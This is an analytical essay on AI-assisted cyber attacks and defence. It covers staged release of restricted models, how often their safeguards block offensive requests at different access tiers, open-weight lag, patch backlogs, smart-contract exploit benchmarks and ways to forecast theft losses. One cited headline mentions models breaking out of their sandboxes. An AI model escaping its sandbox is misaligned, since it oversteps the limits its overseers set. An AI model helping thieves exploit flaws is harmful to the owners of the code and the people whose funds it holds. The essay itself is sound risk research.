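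Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said on May 22 that no AI developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards in May, but the short interval is a reason for outsiders to test them.

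The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, blocks requests to write exploits and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos is for users Anthropic has vetted. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean the drop came from fewer false alarms, but the number of blocked requests can't show whether more attacks also got through.

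In October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, and a test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much depends on vetting users. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* reports that the lowest level, for defensive work, blocked 46 of 50 attempts at offensive tasks at some point. The next level, for authorised simulated attacks, blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. Someone who broke into an account at that level would have a model capable of carrying out attacks, although Anthropic keeps some blocks in place and retains data to watch for abuse.

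OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't vet the users or withdraw the model later, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. The lag between the best restricted models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough upper limit on the head start that staged release can provide. Epoch AI puts this lag at about four months in general, and the UK AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

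A model a few months behind the leader could take far less money. If simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months, a model four months behind would take about an eighth as much, and one seven months behind about a fortieth. But on CyberChainBench, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million, almost as much as Claude Opus 4.7's $45.5 million.

That near tie overstates how close the models are, because a few contracts holding large sums can determine a dollar total, and the agents already knew what the flaw was and where to find it. When the agents had to identify the flaw themselves, Huang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 succeeded in 33.8% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 22.6%. With 541 cases, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.7 was a public model, and the test did not include Mythos Preview. The near tie therefore suggests that thieves who already know about a flaw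 gain little from paying for a leading public model, but it doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with the restricted ones.

The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. If so, thieves could recognise those flaws despite the restrictions on Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than searching a whole program for it, and a thief would still have to write the exploit.

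### The rise in disclosed flaws

Defenders have found more flaws since Mythos Preview came out. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before Mythos Preview was about 490.

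Epoch AI cautions that some of this rise may come from more spending on searches, since Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in model credits. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview, about 12 times as many. Here too, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the model without knowing how much Mozilla spent on each search.

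Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round of searching with newer Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. He said Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results. Since the easier bugs were already gone, the doubling is decent evidence that the model improved, unless Mozilla also searched much harder.

Large companies usually publish a flaw in their own products together with its fix, so a rise in disclosed flaws is partly a rise in repairs and doesn't mean more thefts. Ullrich, of the SANS Internet Storm Center, counted 622 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's July 2026 update, two of which attackers had already exploited. Marinho (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, counted 418 in the next update, one of which had already been exploited. Attackers were therefore known to have exploited about 0.3% of these flaws before the fixes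 came out. But a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can exploit more of these flaws while customers delay installing the update.

### How quickly owners fix them

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such projects. On November 2, it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
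|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. That period is as long as the longest open-weight lag in the UK AI Security Institute's estimate. Many of the reports were much newer, however, and the count excludes some unannounced fixes.

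Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of them had reached maintainers, so about 4,100 were apparently still unreported. Faster reporting might not help much, because some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down while they work on patches.

Anthropic's May update gives an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity bug. This makes repairs sound faster than they are, because the average leaves out bugs that are still open, and maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them.

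Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to report the flaw to a volunteer first. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, its users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code with Opus 4.7.

The backlog in open-source projects seems to be growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that 9.8% of 26,153 findings, or about 2,560, had reached maintainers almost five months into the project. By November, the number that had reached maintainers had roughly doubled, while the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard had risen only from 421 to 629. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's records are inconsistent. When the dashboard showed 421 patches, Garrity found only 202 in the detailed ledger.

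Many of the open flaws may matter less than Anthropic's headline numbers suggest. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on which flaws deserve attention first, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also objects that almost none of the flaws have been patched and that Anthropic withholds the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is standard practice and protects users, but it means outsiders have to trust the totals for months.

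### Contracts that nobody can change

Smart contracts are harder to repair than most software because a contract's code normally can't change once it is on the blockchain. Developers who want to be able to make repairs use a proxy, a contract that holds the funds and forwards each request to a second contract containing the program's logic. To fix a flaw, the owner points the proxy to a corrected version of the second contract.

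Only 153 of the 541 attacked contracts in CyberChainBench used a proxy, so nobody could change the code of the other 388, or 72%. With that share in the formula, a four-month head start leaves 79% of flaws open if half of the repairable ones are fixed every two months, compared with 25% if every flaw could be repaired. The share of unchangeable contracts may be lower among all contracts, since owners of upgradeable ones can fix flaws before a theft puts the contract in a benchmark like this. The owner of an unchangeable contract may also be able to pause it, if the developers included that function, or ask depositors to withdraw their money.

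Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could write patches for 94 of the contracts with proxies. They gave the agents the type of flaw, the faulty function and the transactions from the real attack. A patch had to block that attack and let earlier legitimate transactions go through as before.

| Model | Average exploit score | Successful patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 19.1% |
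| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | 7.4% |

The researchers name GPT-5.5's 23.4% as the best patching result, although one of their tables lists GPT-5.2 at 24.5%. Another lists GPT-5.2 at 17.5%, which can't be a share of 94 cases, because 16 successes would be 17.0% and 17 would be 18.1%. The 17.5% would fit 10 successes in 57 cases, so it may come from an unfinished run.

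With either figure, OpenAI's newer models show no clear progress at patching. The standard error is about four percentage points, enough to explain the differences between their patching scores. Over the same releases, the exploit score more than doubled. If this pattern held elsewhere, each new generation would help thieves more than it helped the people repairing contracts.

This result may not hold elsewhere because it depends heavily on the test. On EVMbench, hints more than doubled the patching score. The two columns in the table also use different cases and scoring rules, with partial credit given for exploits but not for patches.

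Stopping an attack is often easier than keeping the contract working. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its patches also kept the contract working. Huang and colleagues attribute this to trivial patches that break the contract for legitimate users. Such a patch could still be useful in an emergency, because an owner might prefer a contract that nobody can use for a day to one that has been emptied.

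DeepSeek V4 Pro's low patching score also affects the balance between attackers and defenders. A thief with this model can exploit known flaws almost as well as one with Opus 4.7, but an owner with it would produce only about a third as many working patches as an owner with Opus 4.7.

### Who gains more

The argument that AI favors defenders is strongest before software is released, when developers can fix flaws without competing against an attacker and can still change code that will later be fixed in place. For this reason, Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far more secure in the long run. It sees the main danger in the period when people find flaws quickly but repair them slowly.

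For frozen contracts, that period could last a long time. Even if a contract passes a scan by the best model of 2026, thieves will be able to search it with the models of 2028, and its owner won't be able to fix any flaws they find. Scanning before release therefore protects a contract much better against thieves using today's models than against those using later ones.

Some crypto firms say they can't get the strongest models, while thieves can use open-weight ones without permission. This complaint was more justified in April, when Anthropic chose about 50 partners whose software much of the internet depends on, than it is now. According to ENTER.CO, the defensive level of the October programme is open to companies, small teams and individual researchers who have a record of reporting flaws. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can also scan code with Mythos 5.2 through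 Claude Security without joining the verification programme. A small crypto project may still find the cost or the application a burden.

People with access to a model still have to sort its findings. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that the bug bounty platform HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Many reports to such platforms are duplicates or describe flaws that don't exist. HackenProof now lets AI sort 70% of its reports without human help. The developers of Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, require researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's coin, for each report they want considered for a bounty.

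Thieves have less sorting to do because they can test exploits on a private copy of the blockchain and discard any that fail. Defenders can also ask for a working exploit as proof of a flaw, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write exploits to check its own findings. But defenders who require a working exploit with every report may miss a real flaw that the reporter couldn't exploit, while a thief needs only one exploit that works.

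Owners can also reduce losses without finding every flaw. Mike Blank, of the blockchain company R3, told Ng that crypto teams should worry less about the number of attacks than about how much a single breach can take. In his example, a stolen key could drain everything from one protocol but only pause operations in another. The same applies to flaws in code. If a contract holding $50 million lets at most $500,000 leave per day and its owner can stop withdrawals within a day, a thief would get at most $500,000 unless the flaw is in the limit itself. A better model for finding flaws wouldn't raise that maximum.

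## How exploit benchmarks could be used to forecast losses

The simplest forecast extends the trend in simulated revenue. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 contracts, and Cheng and colleagues report that revenue has recently doubled every 0.7 months. OpenAI estimates that smart contracts secure more than $100 billion. The distance between the two sums is:

log₂($100 billion / $35 million) ≈ 11.5 doublings

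At 0.7 months each, those doublings take about eight months, from April to December 2026. At the 1.3 months that Xiao and colleagues found for 2025, they take about 15 months and end in July 2027.

| Date | Doubling every 0.7 months | Doubling every 1.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $35 million | $35 million |
| July 2026 | $680 million | $170 million |
| October 2026 | $13 billion | $860 million |
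| December 2026 | $96 billion | $2.5 billion |

Recorded losses have not followed the faster line. CertiK counted $1.26 billion in crypto losses of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, and PeckShield counted $268.8 million for November, when the faster line had already passed $35 billion. The slower line's figure for October, $860 million, is close to a quarter's recorded losses only by coincidence, because the line tracks what one agent takes from 12 vulnerable contracts, while the recorded total includes stolen keys and break-ins at exchanges.

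The money available to steal has hardly grown either. Deposits in decentralised finance rose from about $119 billion in 2025 to roughly $130 billion in the second quarter of 2026. To take $100 billion, agents would have to empty nearly every contract, including those with no exploitable flaw.

An S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens, avoids impossible totals but needs a ceiling. One version is:

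R = E / (1 + E/K)

Here E is the exponential forecast and K is the ceiling. When E is $35 million, a ceiling of $1 billion gives a forecast of $33.8 million, and a ceiling of $100 billion gives almost exactly $35 million. Benchmark scores are far too noisy to reveal a 3% difference, so a forecaster can't use the results so far to determine which ceiling is right and needs data on the contracts instead.

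### Expected loss, term by term

A better model starts with the money at risk and asks what has to happen before a thief ends up with it:

L = Σᵢ Vᵢ · aᵢ · pᵢ · qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)

L is the expected loss in a year, and i runs over classes of targets with similar balances and defences, such as large audited lending contracts or old token contracts. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | What a benchmark measures | Other data needed |
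|---|---|---|---|
| V | Money held by the class | Nothing | Balances and coin prices |
| a | Share of that money in contracts that thieves attack | Nothing directly | Counts of attempts, including failures |
| p | Chance that an attack succeeds | Success on contracts with a flaw | How many contracts have a flaw |
| q | Share of the contract's money that a successful thief takes | Extraction ratio | How much of the balance a flaw exposes |
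| d | Share of the taken money that owners or others stop or recover | Nothing | Records of freezes, rescues and returns |

The success rate on past thefts overstates p because all of those contracts had an exploitable flaw. A forecaster has to multiply that rate by the share of all contracts that have one. If that share were 0.1%, an agent that exploits 56% of vulnerable contracts would succeed on 0.056% of contracts picked at random. Xiao and colleagues' scan of contracts with no known flaws had a success rate of 0.07%. This kind of rate is more useful for forecasting, but theirs is based on only two finds.

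The extraction ratio also needs to be converted, because it compares the amount the agent took with the amount the original thief took, not with the contract's balance. Suppose a contract holds $50 million and a flaw exposes $600,000. An agent that takes all $600,000 has an extraction ratio of 100% if the thief took the same amount, but q is only 1.2%.

The share attacked, a, is probably the hardest term to estimate. It depends on what a search costs, who has access to which models and how much thieves fear arrest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, so failed attempts are largely missing from the data. CSIS's *Who Pays?* adds that many vulnerabilities never lead to an attack and many attacks cause no significant loss, although a single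 effective route can do billions of dollars in damage.

Measuring a as a share of money rather than of contracts also matters. If one contract holds $91 million and nine others hold $1 million each, a thief who attacks one in ten might put $1 million or $91 million at risk. Thieves can see the balances and target the largest, so a forecaster who averages over contracts will usually get too low a figure.

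The Binance theft shows how large the correction for d can be, since the exchange froze or intercepted about 45% of the money. Customer assets that Binance replaced at its own expense shouldn't count towards d.

### Added and replaced loss

Even a perfect forecast of what thieves will take using AI doesn't give the harm that AI adds, because they would have taken some of the money anyway. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore subtract a baseline:

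Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack can be estimated as N × P × h, where N is the number of attacks in a year, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Adding up the results for each kind of attack gives the total.

An AI theft adds no loss if a human thief would otherwise have stolen the same money. Human thieves stole from every contract in SCONE-bench, so only the amount an AI takes beyond what the original thief took could count as added loss. SCONE-bench's totals don't list that amount separately.

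A human attacker soon exploited the smaller of Xiao and colleagues' two zero-days, so an AI theft would only have replaced that loss. A white-hat rescued the money exposed by the larger one, so an AI theft would have added about $2,500 to total losses, provided that no human thief would have reached the money first.

Replacement isn't always one for one, because a human thief who finds a contract already empty may attack another and add to the total loss. The size of a theft also depends on its date. The larger flaw was worth far more in June 2025 than in October, so a thief who found it sooner could have done more damage. If a contract is growing fast, an early theft could do less damage than a later one, because it would expose the flaw before most depositors arrived.

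Added loss can also be negative. If owners use AI to fix flaws that human thieves would have found, total losses may fall even while some thieves use AI successfully. A forecast that counts only thefts committed with AI would leave out this reduction.

### One forecast with invented inputs

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much thieves using AI agents will take from smart contracts next year. All inputs in this example are invented. Large contracts hold $100 billion in total, and small or old ones hold $5 billion.

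| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large contracts: share attacked** | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Share taken | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share stopped or recovered | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Loss | $10 million | $140 million | $1,080 million |
| **Small contracts: share attacked** | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share taken | 50% | 75% | 75% |
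| Share stopped or recovered | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Loss | $10 million | $60 million | $270 million |
| **Total loss** | $20 million | $200 million | $1,350 million |
| Share that human thieves would have taken anyway | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Added loss** | $4 million | $100 million | $1,080 million |

For large contracts in the middle case, the calculation is:

$100 billion × 10% × 5% × 40% × 70% = $140 million

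The high total is about 68 times the low one, and the high added loss is 270 times the low one, although no success rate, share attacked or share taken differs by more than a factor of five between the two cases. A forecaster who is moderately unsure about each input can therefore be extremely unsure about the result.

In this example, a new model that doubled the chance of success in both classes would raise the middle total from $200 million to $400 million. If every attack succeeded, the total would be limited to $3.4 billion, because thieves would still attack only a fraction of the money and take only part of what they attacked. Better agents could raise those shares too, by making searches cheaper or draining contracts more thoroughly. Doubling the share attacked, the chance of success and the share taken would multiply the loss by eight, but none of them can keep doubling for long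 because none can exceed 100%.

The low and high cases shouldn't be read as a confidence interval. It would take a lot of bad luck for every input to be at its worst at once. Suppose four independent inputs each have a 90% chance of lying between half and twice their middle value. Taking all four at their extremes would give a range of 16 times in either direction:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

If the uncertainty in each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the errors partly cancel. The 90% range of the product is then only four times in either direction:

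2^√4 = 4

However, the inputs are probably not independent. An agent that succeeds more often probably also takes more from each contract, and its earnings would attract more thieves. The more strongly the inputs are correlated, the closer the range gets to 16. Forecasters usually handle this with a computer simulation, drawing a complete set of inputs thousands of times and measuring how much the totals vary.

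### Why not forecast the mean

A few very large thefts make up most of the money, so the mean loss depends heavily on how likely the forecaster thinks the largest ones are. A common way to describe such a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

This is the chance that a theft X exceeds x, where m is the smallest theft counted and α sets how quickly large thefts become rare. With m at $1 million, two similar values of α give:

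| | α = 1.2 | α = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Median theft | $1.8 million | $1.9 million |
| 95th percentile | $12 million | $17 million |
| Mean theft | $6 million | $21 million |

The median barely changes and the 95th percentile rises by 43%, but the mean more than triples. A forecaster with records of 100 thefts could easily confuse the two values of α, since the standard error would be about 0.12. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Real losses can't have an infinite mean, but this shows that past thefts may be of little use for estimating the average.

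A median and a 95th percentile are more useful than a single expected value. An exchange or a regulator can use the median to see what an ordinary year would look like and the 95th percentile to judge how bad a year they should be ready for. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount to an expected value.

The Binance theft in October 2026 shows the problem with judging a single-number forecast. By DefiLlama's count, a forecast of $2.4 billion in losses for the first ten months of the year would have looked about right before the theft and more than $6 billion too low afterwards. A forecast with a median of $2.4 billion and a 95th percentile of $8 billion would also have been too low, but it would have shown readers that losses on that scale were conceivable.

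Percentiles have drawbacks. An insurer still needs an estimate of the mean to set premiums that cover its claims over many years. Percentiles also can't be added, so the forecaster has to simulate large and small contracts together to find the 95th percentile for all of them.

Past losses are even less useful for forecasting disasters that have never happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a collection by the AI governance research centre, includes a July 2026 study of attacks on the US power grid. A catastrophe on the scale the study considers would require about 100 million people to lose power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded grid cyberattack has caused. Forecasters can't estimate the odds of such an event by extrapolating from crypto thefts, so they need a separate model of how the attack would work.

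### Testing a forecast

The natural way to test such a forecast is to fit a model to data from 2025, predict losses for 2026 and compare the prediction with recorded losses. The forecaster should name in advance the firm whose count will be used, the kinds of theft that qualify and the date of the count. Firms disagree and revise their totals, so a forecaster who chose afterward could easily pick whichever series fit best. The model may use only benchmark results published by the end of 2025.

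The forecast then needs a baseline that leaves out AI. The simplest baseline uses 2025 losses as the prediction for 2026, while a better one adjusts for deposits, coin prices and the number of new contracts. If a forecast that includes benchmark scores is no more accurate than the baseline, the scores have added nothing to it.

Losses in the second quarter of 2026 offer a rough test of forecasting with the 1.3-month doubling time. Immunefi put losses from DeFi exploits at $680.3 million in 2025, an average of $170 million per quarter. If losses had doubled every 1.3 months from that quarterly level, starting in mid-2025, they would have reached $46 billion. DefiLlama recorded $746 million, or $158 million without the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, neither of which was a smart contract exploit.

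| Forecast | Amount | Error against $746 million | Error against $158 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses stay at the 2025 level | $170 million | 2.1 doublings too low | 0.1 doublings too high |
| Losses double every 1.3 months | $46 billion | 5.9 doublings too high | 8.2 doublings too high |

When errors are measured in doublings, a forecast of half the true amount is as wrong as a forecast of twice that amount. The forecast that ignores AI is more accurate on both counts. The test isn't rigorous, because two firms supplied the data and may define DeFi exploits differently. But different definitions couldn't plausibly explain a 60-fold error.

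AI could have had a larger effect on the number of hacks. TRM Labs counted 83 in the first half of 2025 and 207 in the first half of 2026. A forecast of no change would have been 1.3 doublings too low. A forecast that hacks would grow as fast as the number of contracts that agents exploited on SCONE-bench would have been about 1,600, which is three doublings too high. A forecast that hacks would double would have been only 0.3 doublings too low. But developers also released many more contracts that year, so that last forecast could have been close even if AI did not cause the increase.

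A single year of losses is also weak evidence of whether the forecast's percentiles are right. Suppose the months are independent. If losses have a 5% chance each month of exceeding the forecast's 95th percentile, as they should, there is a 54% chance that they won't exceed it in any of 12 months. If the true chance is 10% per month, the forecast understates the risk, but there is still a 28% chance that losses won't exceed the percentile all year.

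Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events are easier to check. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, used data from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations to predict which machines would be involved in a security incident the following week. They used the first weeks to choose a model. For each later week, they trained the model on all the earlier weeks and tested it on that week.

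Peters and Eian's model was quite good at ranking machines by risk. Given one machine that had an incident and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one that had the incident about 90% of the time. The reported accuracy of over 99.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because only 0.134% of the records involved an incident, so always predicting "no incident" would be right about 99.87% of the time. Peters and Eian also checked calibration, meaning whether incidents occur about as often as the model predicts, and found consistently small errors.

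The same rolling design would suit monthly counts of crypto thefts. It wouldn't predict how much money each theft takes, because Peters and Eian predict only how often incidents happen. They also don't separate incidents that involved AI from those that didn't, so their model can't estimate how much AI adds to losses.

### Forecasts from risk models

Forecasts of AI-enabled losses outside crypto usually start from an estimate of the damage from all cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), puts that damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The report scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, which gave about $200 billion each, and adds $100 billion in spending on defence. The estimate includes a lot of online fraud but leaves out stolen intellectual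 property and damage to reputations.

On this baseline, AI would have to raise cybercrime damage by 0.2% to add $1 billion, by 2% to add $10 billion and by 20% to add $100 billion. Cheaper versions of existing crimes could do this without any new kind of attack. But nobody could see the increase directly, because the true baseline might be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a range much wider than even a $100 billion rise. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the number of people working in fraud operations.

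Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, puts cybercrime losses much higher, at $10.5 trillion in 2025, rising by 2.5% a year to $12.2 trillion in 2031. The 2025 figure is 21 times Lukosiute and colleagues' baseline, so an increase of only 1% from AI would add about $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that cybersecurity vendors may publish inflated estimates to gain attention. The forecast growth is also oddly slow for a period of rapid AI progress, but Cybersecurity Ventures argues that cybercrime is already so large and profitable that its growth will level off.

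Murray and colleagues, several of them at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, connect benchmark scores to damage more directly. In 2025 they built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four quantities:

Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One method divides an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplies the chances of completing each one to get the chance of success. It then estimates how each quantity in the calculation would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from BountyBench and from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier pilot that did this for a single step,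 the creation of malware, and found that the models of the time helped attackers slightly.

For the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. Each simulation drew all its inputs from one expert, so that an expert who was optimistic about one step could also be optimistic about the others.

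With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine models and below it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Those two estimates were lower partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high-damage tail and lowered the mean. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

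The human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about the number of attackers and the damage per attack. This is a serious problem for forecasting because a benchmark score helps least with estimating those two quantities. The score gives the experts a fixed point to reason from, but they still have to estimate the dollar losses using their own judgement.

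Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative, not as a forecast. They assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions, and they leave out improvements in defence. Their models could eventually be tested by comparing the predicted damage with ransomware losses at small companies, though such losses are poorly recorded. One of their settings describes an AI that can solve every Cybench task, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were reporting scores of about 93% on that benchmark, though BountyBench was still far from solved.

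### A $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year to the $500 billion baseline, an increase of almost 14%. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, all crimes committed by low-skilled attackers.

The researchers' main evidence of capability is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed two and Mythos Preview completed six. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed three of ten. But they use this test only for the group of more skilled attackers that includes ransomware gangs. Most of the $67.9 billion therefore depends on assumptions about crimes that the test doesn't measure.

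The headline figure leaves out defence. The researchers show what would happen if better defences cancelled part of the low-skilled crime:

| Share of low-skilled crime cancelled | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

The researchers set most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the starting values to add up to $500 billion. Because the result scales with that baseline, it would be about $14 billion if cybercrime cost $100 billion, and $136 billion if it cost $1 trillion. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year anywhere in that range. This seems plausible, but the range reflects uncertainty about the baseline, not about how much AI helps attackers.

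To keep added harm below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues propose this as a target for auditors but don't claim that any existing restrictions meet it.

The forecast cannot be checked yet because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Even if it had, a 14% rise would be too small to detect with the data that Lukosiute and colleagues describe.

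### Insurers and expert panels

Insurance forecasts tend to be quoted as evidence about losses even when they predict premiums. Claims Journal's *Research Report Shows Cyber Insurance Growing 15% in 2026* (2025) covers a prediction by the research firm Forrester that premiums would rise 15%, partly because of AI. Premiums could rise that much without attackers taking any more money, if more companies bought cover or companies bought more of it. Forrester's analyst Rohit Makhijani compares adopting AI to owning a bigger house, which needs more insurance because there is more to lose.

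Expert panels have produced forecasts that are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about losses reported to the FBI. Those came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

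Surveyed experts forecast that losses by 2031 would be 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. They gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if progress was rapid. Many expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause, but exploit benchmarks don't test for it.

The forecast for rapid progress is surprisingly modest. It implies that losses will grow by about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, while reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At the forecast rate, losses would double roughly every three and a half years, compared with every 0.7 to 1.3 months for revenue on SCONE-bench. The experts may expect defences to improve, or they may be reluctant to extend a steep trend for six more years.

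In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031, which implies a chance of about 15% by then. That figure isn't the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack, because fifty deaths would be enough to qualify and forecasters also had military systems and errors in critical infrastructure in mind.

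The FBI's total for 2026, due in 2027, will be the first check on the loss forecasts. The experts' two medians for that year are only $6 billion apart, and the total counts only losses that victims report. If more victims report their losses, the total could reach $31 billion without any increase in crime.
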